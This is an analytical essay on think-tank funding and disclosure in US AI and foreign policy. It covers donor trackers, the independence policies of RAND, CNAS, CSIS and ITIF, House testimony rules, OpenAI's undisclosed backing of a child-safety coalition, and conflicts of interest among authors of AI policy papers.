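The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint and publishes Responsible Statecraft, tracks what the 75 leading US foreign policy think tanks receive from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. According to its latest findings, published in March 2026 in *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, the 75 received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. CNAS received $1.42 million from contractors, about a tenth of its revenue that year. Only the Atlantic Council received more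 from contractors, at $2.53 million.

These totals are minimums, because 30 of the 75 think tanks disclose nothing about their donors. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the tracker found 18 of 50 that disclosed nothing. The share rose from 36 to 40 percent, but the newer list includes more institutes, so the rise does not show that think tanks have become more secretive. In a separate survey by On Think Tanks, which studies the sector worldwide, only 35 percent of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa.

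The tracker does not cover philanthropic foundations, so it misses Coefficient Giving's grants, the largest known AI-related gifts to these institutes. It also does not count AI companies as a group.

The Quincy Institute also reads too much into its figures when it suggests that the funding might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. Its examples include AEI, which it lists among the institutes that reveal nothing about their donors, so donor data cannot explain AEI's position. One AEI donor is known because OpenAI announced its 2026 grant for AEI's work on jobs. The America First Policy Institute told Responsible Statecraft that it takes no money from companies, governments or foreign entities, but it also publishes no donor list, so readers cannot check this.

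Even a long list of donors can leave out where the money originally came from. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, names supporters who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025, but not how much each gave. Several of them, such as Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, hold money for other donors and pass it on at their request. RAND identifies Coefficient as the source of one such gift, but for most of the others it names only the intermediary.

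### Disclosure on each report

Few people look up a donor list before they read a report, so some think tanks also name the funder on the work itself. CSIS promises in *Financial Information* to disclose "any specific project support" on its publication and event pages. If a chip maker paid for a study of chips, for example, an official would see that on the study's page.

The word "specific" limits the promise. CSIS's *Our Donors* distinguishes money for particular projects from unrestricted support, which the institute can spend as it likes. If Nvidia gives unrestricted money and CSIS uses it to pay a chip researcher, the researcher's report need not mention Nvidia. Unrestricted gifts are usually better for independence, because the donor doesn't choose the project, but they are easier to overlook. A note naming any unrestricted donor with an obvious stake in the subject would solve most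 of this problem with little effort.

### Limits on one funder, recusal and review

Limiting each funder's share of its funding protects a think tank from a donor's threat to leave. Brookings told POGO that no donor supplied more than 5 percent of its funding. An institute with a firm 5 percent limit would need at least 20 donors, and losing one would hurt the institute without endangering it.

Such a limit would be hard on smaller and newer institutes. CNAS had an annual budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Good Ventures' first AI grant, spread evenly over its three years, equalled about an eighth of that each year. CSET could not have opened under a 5 percent limit, because Open Philanthropy paid to create it. Even with the limit, a research team within a large institution could still rely on one donor, and twenty donors from the same industry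 could have much the same interest.

Recusal means keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the work it affects. CSET requires employees to tell their managers about outside roles and interests. It records these in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and whenever a new project starts. It can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off the project. This is one of the better systems among AI think tanks because it covers people's interests as well as the institution's donors, but outsiders cannot read the register. Recusal also works badly for think-tank leaders, as the cases of those on Anthropic's trust showed.

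Review by people outside a project can catch weak evidence and unfair treatment of rejected options. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply from the start of a project through to the finished product. Under them, researchers should include the full range of perspectives on an issue and report their sources of support. But reviewers can do little about a study that nobody commissioned, and they cannot review work that bypasses them, as Jeff Alstott's licensing plan did at RAND.

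### What witnesses must declare to the House

The House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to declare federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months if the money relates to the hearing (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). They must also state the amounts. In January 2021 the House added the question about fiduciary roles (Responsible Statecraft, 2021).

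The rule misses the funding most relevant to AI policy because it covers money from governments but not from companies or foundations. A CNAS researcher who testified on chip exports might have to declare a Pentagon contract, but not gifts from Nvidia, Amazon or Coefficient.

Witnesses can also avoid part of the rule by testifying as individuals. They must report payments to any organisation they represent, but on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* they can choose "self" instead of "organization". POGO examined forms from 2016 to 2018 and found Brookings scholars testifying in a personal capacity, though they usually added a link to Brookings' donor list. The House Rules Committee confirmed that witnesses invited as individuals did not have to disclose their employer's funding. Yet committees almost always introduced the Brookings scholars by their Brookings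 titles.

In 2021 Representative Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed that witnesses list their employer's foreign government donors regardless of the capacity in which they testified, according to Axios' *First look* (2021). The current rule still covers only the organisation a witness represents.

Compliance was also poor when POGO checked. About 77 percent of outside witnesses before the Armed Services Committee had no public form, though the committee said it had received some that it had not posted. The House rule did not cover the September 2023 Senate hearing where researchers from RAND, CSIS and CSET advised on AI, and the Senate had no such rule.

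### Four written policies compared

RAND, CNAS, CSIS and ITIF, which is the most industry-friendly of the four, all say they are independent, but they promise different things.

| Think tank | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Research "guided solely by evidence and data" | Clients and grantmakers largely drive the choice of topics |
| CNAS | "Full control over any content" that a gift funds | CNAS spends the money in accordance with donors' "wishes" |
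| CSIS | Names "any specific project support" on its publications | Unrestricted gifts need not appear there |
| ITIF | "Editorial independence" under an internal code of ethics | Its donor list gives no amounts and includes an anonymous donor |

RAND acknowledges that its sponsors mostly set its research questions, which is normal for a contract researcher. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists staff training, project screening and a duty to disclose conflicts of interest as protections for its findings. RAND also says it does not advocate specific policies, which is hard to reconcile with the drafts its staff gave the White House for Biden's executive order.

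CNAS makes the strongest promise about content, and puts it in a letter to every donor of $250 or more. But it also offers corporate partners "opportunities to participate in select research initiatives". A company that takes part in the research could influence it before anyone edits the text.

ITIF is the most open about its outlook. It "opposes policies that inhibit" innovation, and says its goals and values determine which issues it prioritises. Readers therefore know roughly what to expect, which may help them more than a claim of neutrality would. Its funding is less clear, because its list of funders would look the same whether Nvidia had given $11,000 or $1 million.

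The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* is worded more strictly, allowing money only from donors who "do not seek to influence or interfere with" its research and recommendations. The institute also received one of OpenAI's 2026 policy grants. It can keep its promise about findings, but OpenAI still chose which project to pay for. No institute that accepts project grants can fully avoid donors influencing which projects it carries out.

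### The coalition behind a child-safety campaign

Disclosure rules for think tanks cover the money they receive. A group may also not know who is asking for its support, as happened to several child-safety groups in 2026.

On 9 January, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced their joint support for a California ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to use technology to establish users' ages, give parents more control and stop advertising aimed at children. The alliance was a surprise because, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored the year before.

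In March other advocates, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked activist organisations across the country to endorse a set of child-safety proposals. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* summarises what organisers told the San Francisco Standard. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and OpenAI funded it, but the organisers said nobody had told them. The proposals closely resembled the measure OpenAI was backing. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out, and one organiser called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that the company pledged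 $10 million.

In OpenAI's defence, its support for the measure had been public since January, and the coalition had almost the same name as the measure. Local television also reported OpenAI's involvement, although it described the company as "joining" the group, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A careful organiser could have connected the coalition to OpenAI. But people asked for an endorsement should not have to investigate who is asking, and the email could have disclosed OpenAI's involvement in one sentence.

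A donor list would not have helped, because the groups had not taken OpenAI's money. They lent their reputations, which were valuable to the company because the groups looked independent of it. The same could happen to a think tank that signs a joint letter. A sensible rule would require the organiser to name whoever founded and paid for the campaign before asking anyone to sign.

### OpenAI's statement against astroturfing

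Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing. The company promised to argue "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The coalition's emails were unacceptable by that standard, but the statement did not mention them.

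OpenAI wrote its statement mainly to distance itself from Leading the Future, the political committee to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* tested that claim. Nathan Leamer, who runs the committee's sister organisation, Build American AI, had told the publication in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. OpenAI also said that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the committee but was no longer involved. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's personal gift, and no payment by the company has come to light. Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run accounts on X under false identities.

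Some of OpenAI's later conduct fits its promise better. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in its own name to support SB 1119, a bill on chatbots and children. In November, it committed $2 million to research on AI and children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Publishing negative findings matters because a funder can otherwise benefit when unwelcome results go unpublished.

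### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Authors can also have conflicts of interest, even when no funder has paid for their article. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers argued that policymakers should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies on AI risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that five of the seventeen had industry positions that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, later co-led California's expert panel.

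In the only known response, the authors added a note in October 2024 acknowledging that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" beyond their universities and saying that the article gave their personal views. The note did not name the authors or companies involved, although a full list would have taken two lines. Casper and colleagues were right to find this inadequate. Most of the unlisted jobs were easy to look up, but an official who reads a policy article signed by professors has no reason to search for them.

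The conflict does not settle the argument about evidence. Casper and colleagues argue separately that too high a standard of evidence is self-defeating. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and some harms are difficult to measure before they happen, so a government that waits for proof may never collect it. The paper therefore calls for early rules designed to produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose. It also notes that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to be suspicious of such calls from industry, but it does not show that the seventeen authors wanted delay.

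The two sides are closer than the accusation suggests. The 2024 article reserved its high standard for the most far-reaching policies and also called for evaluations and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a definite role. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped write the 2025 California report, which recommended the kind of rules for producing evidence that his critics had asked for. The undisclosed jobs gave readers good reason to check the article's argument, but they were a poor guide to what some of its authors would recommend next.

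### Auditing a report on chip sales

Critics of think tanks often just compare a report's conclusion with a list of donors. Responsible Statecraft, for example, links a CSIS brief supporting the Golden Dome missile shield to gifts of at least $250,000 each from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and other likely contractors. The article does not check whether CSIS's missile specialists held the same view before those gifts. A fuller audit also covers the authors, their access to information and what they disclosed. IFP's late-2025 assessment of chip sales to China is a useful example.

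Saif Khan worked on export controls with colleagues at IFP after he left government. He knew the controls better than almost anyone, but he was also judging whether to loosen a policy of the administration he had served.

**Funders.** Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, supports IFP.

**Access.** Analysts can estimate how chip sales would affect the American lead in computing power without Nvidia's permission, using the chips' performance and the number sold. Other researchers can therefore challenge IFP's estimate, which they could not do with METR's redacted evidence. Khan may also have known things from his government work that he could not publish.

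IFP's biography of Khan lists his government posts, and Coefficient's support for IFP is public. The link to Anthropic is much harder to find because it runs through the investments of Coefficient's donors. Even a careful funding note would normally name Coefficient but not its donors' investments.

The report's conclusion suits both Coefficient and Anthropic. It goes against Nvidia's interest, but Nvidia is not a known funder of IFP. The report therefore does not pass the test of reaching a conclusion its funder would dislike.

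Khan's record makes it less likely that funding alone explains his advice. The same funder supported CSET when he opposed a broad ban on AI chip sales there and IFP when he later warned against such sales. A sceptic could reply that the donors had little or no stake in Anthropic in January 2021, when the company was only just starting. But Khan also spent the years in between in government, where he watched Nvidia design new chips to get around the rules.

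It is most reasonable to consider IFP's estimate on its merits and to seek a second opinion on its policy advice from someone without a link to Anthropic or Nvidia. That person may be hard to find, since CNAS, for example, takes money from both Nvidia and Coefficient. An institute with many donors will nearly always disappoint one and please another, so a single conclusion against a donor's interest is weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

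### Publicly funded expertise

Public money is the most direct way to reduce dependence on AI companies and their investors. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, as Moran proposes, would be one way to provide that expertise. Public funding would help most with the choice of research questions, because Congress could pay for studies of subjects that company grants leave out, such as legal liability.

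Public funding can also carry conditions. Institutions that take research money from the US Public Health Service must have standards for identifying and managing conflicts of interest, as RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) explains. Congress could attach a similar condition to grants for AI policy research. It would cover authors' outside jobs as well as donors, addressing the omission Casper and colleagues complained about.

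The main objection is that government has interests too, since it buys AI systems, competes with other countries and defends its own policies. RAND got less than 1 percent of its revenue from private companies in fiscal 2025 and most of it from federal agencies, so losing Nvidia's support would hurt it much less than losing the Pentagon's. In 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Congress can be just as unreliable, and in 1995 it stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment.

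Better design would reduce these dangers. An agency should not control the funding of research on its own decisions. Grants that last longer than one Congress would be harder to use as a threat, and a guaranteed right to publish unclassified findings would stop officials from suppressing them. A research office that answered to both parties in Congress could criticise the Pentagon's AI purchases more freely than a Pentagon contractor can. It would be less able to criticise Congress, so the country would still need institutes with private donors to do that.
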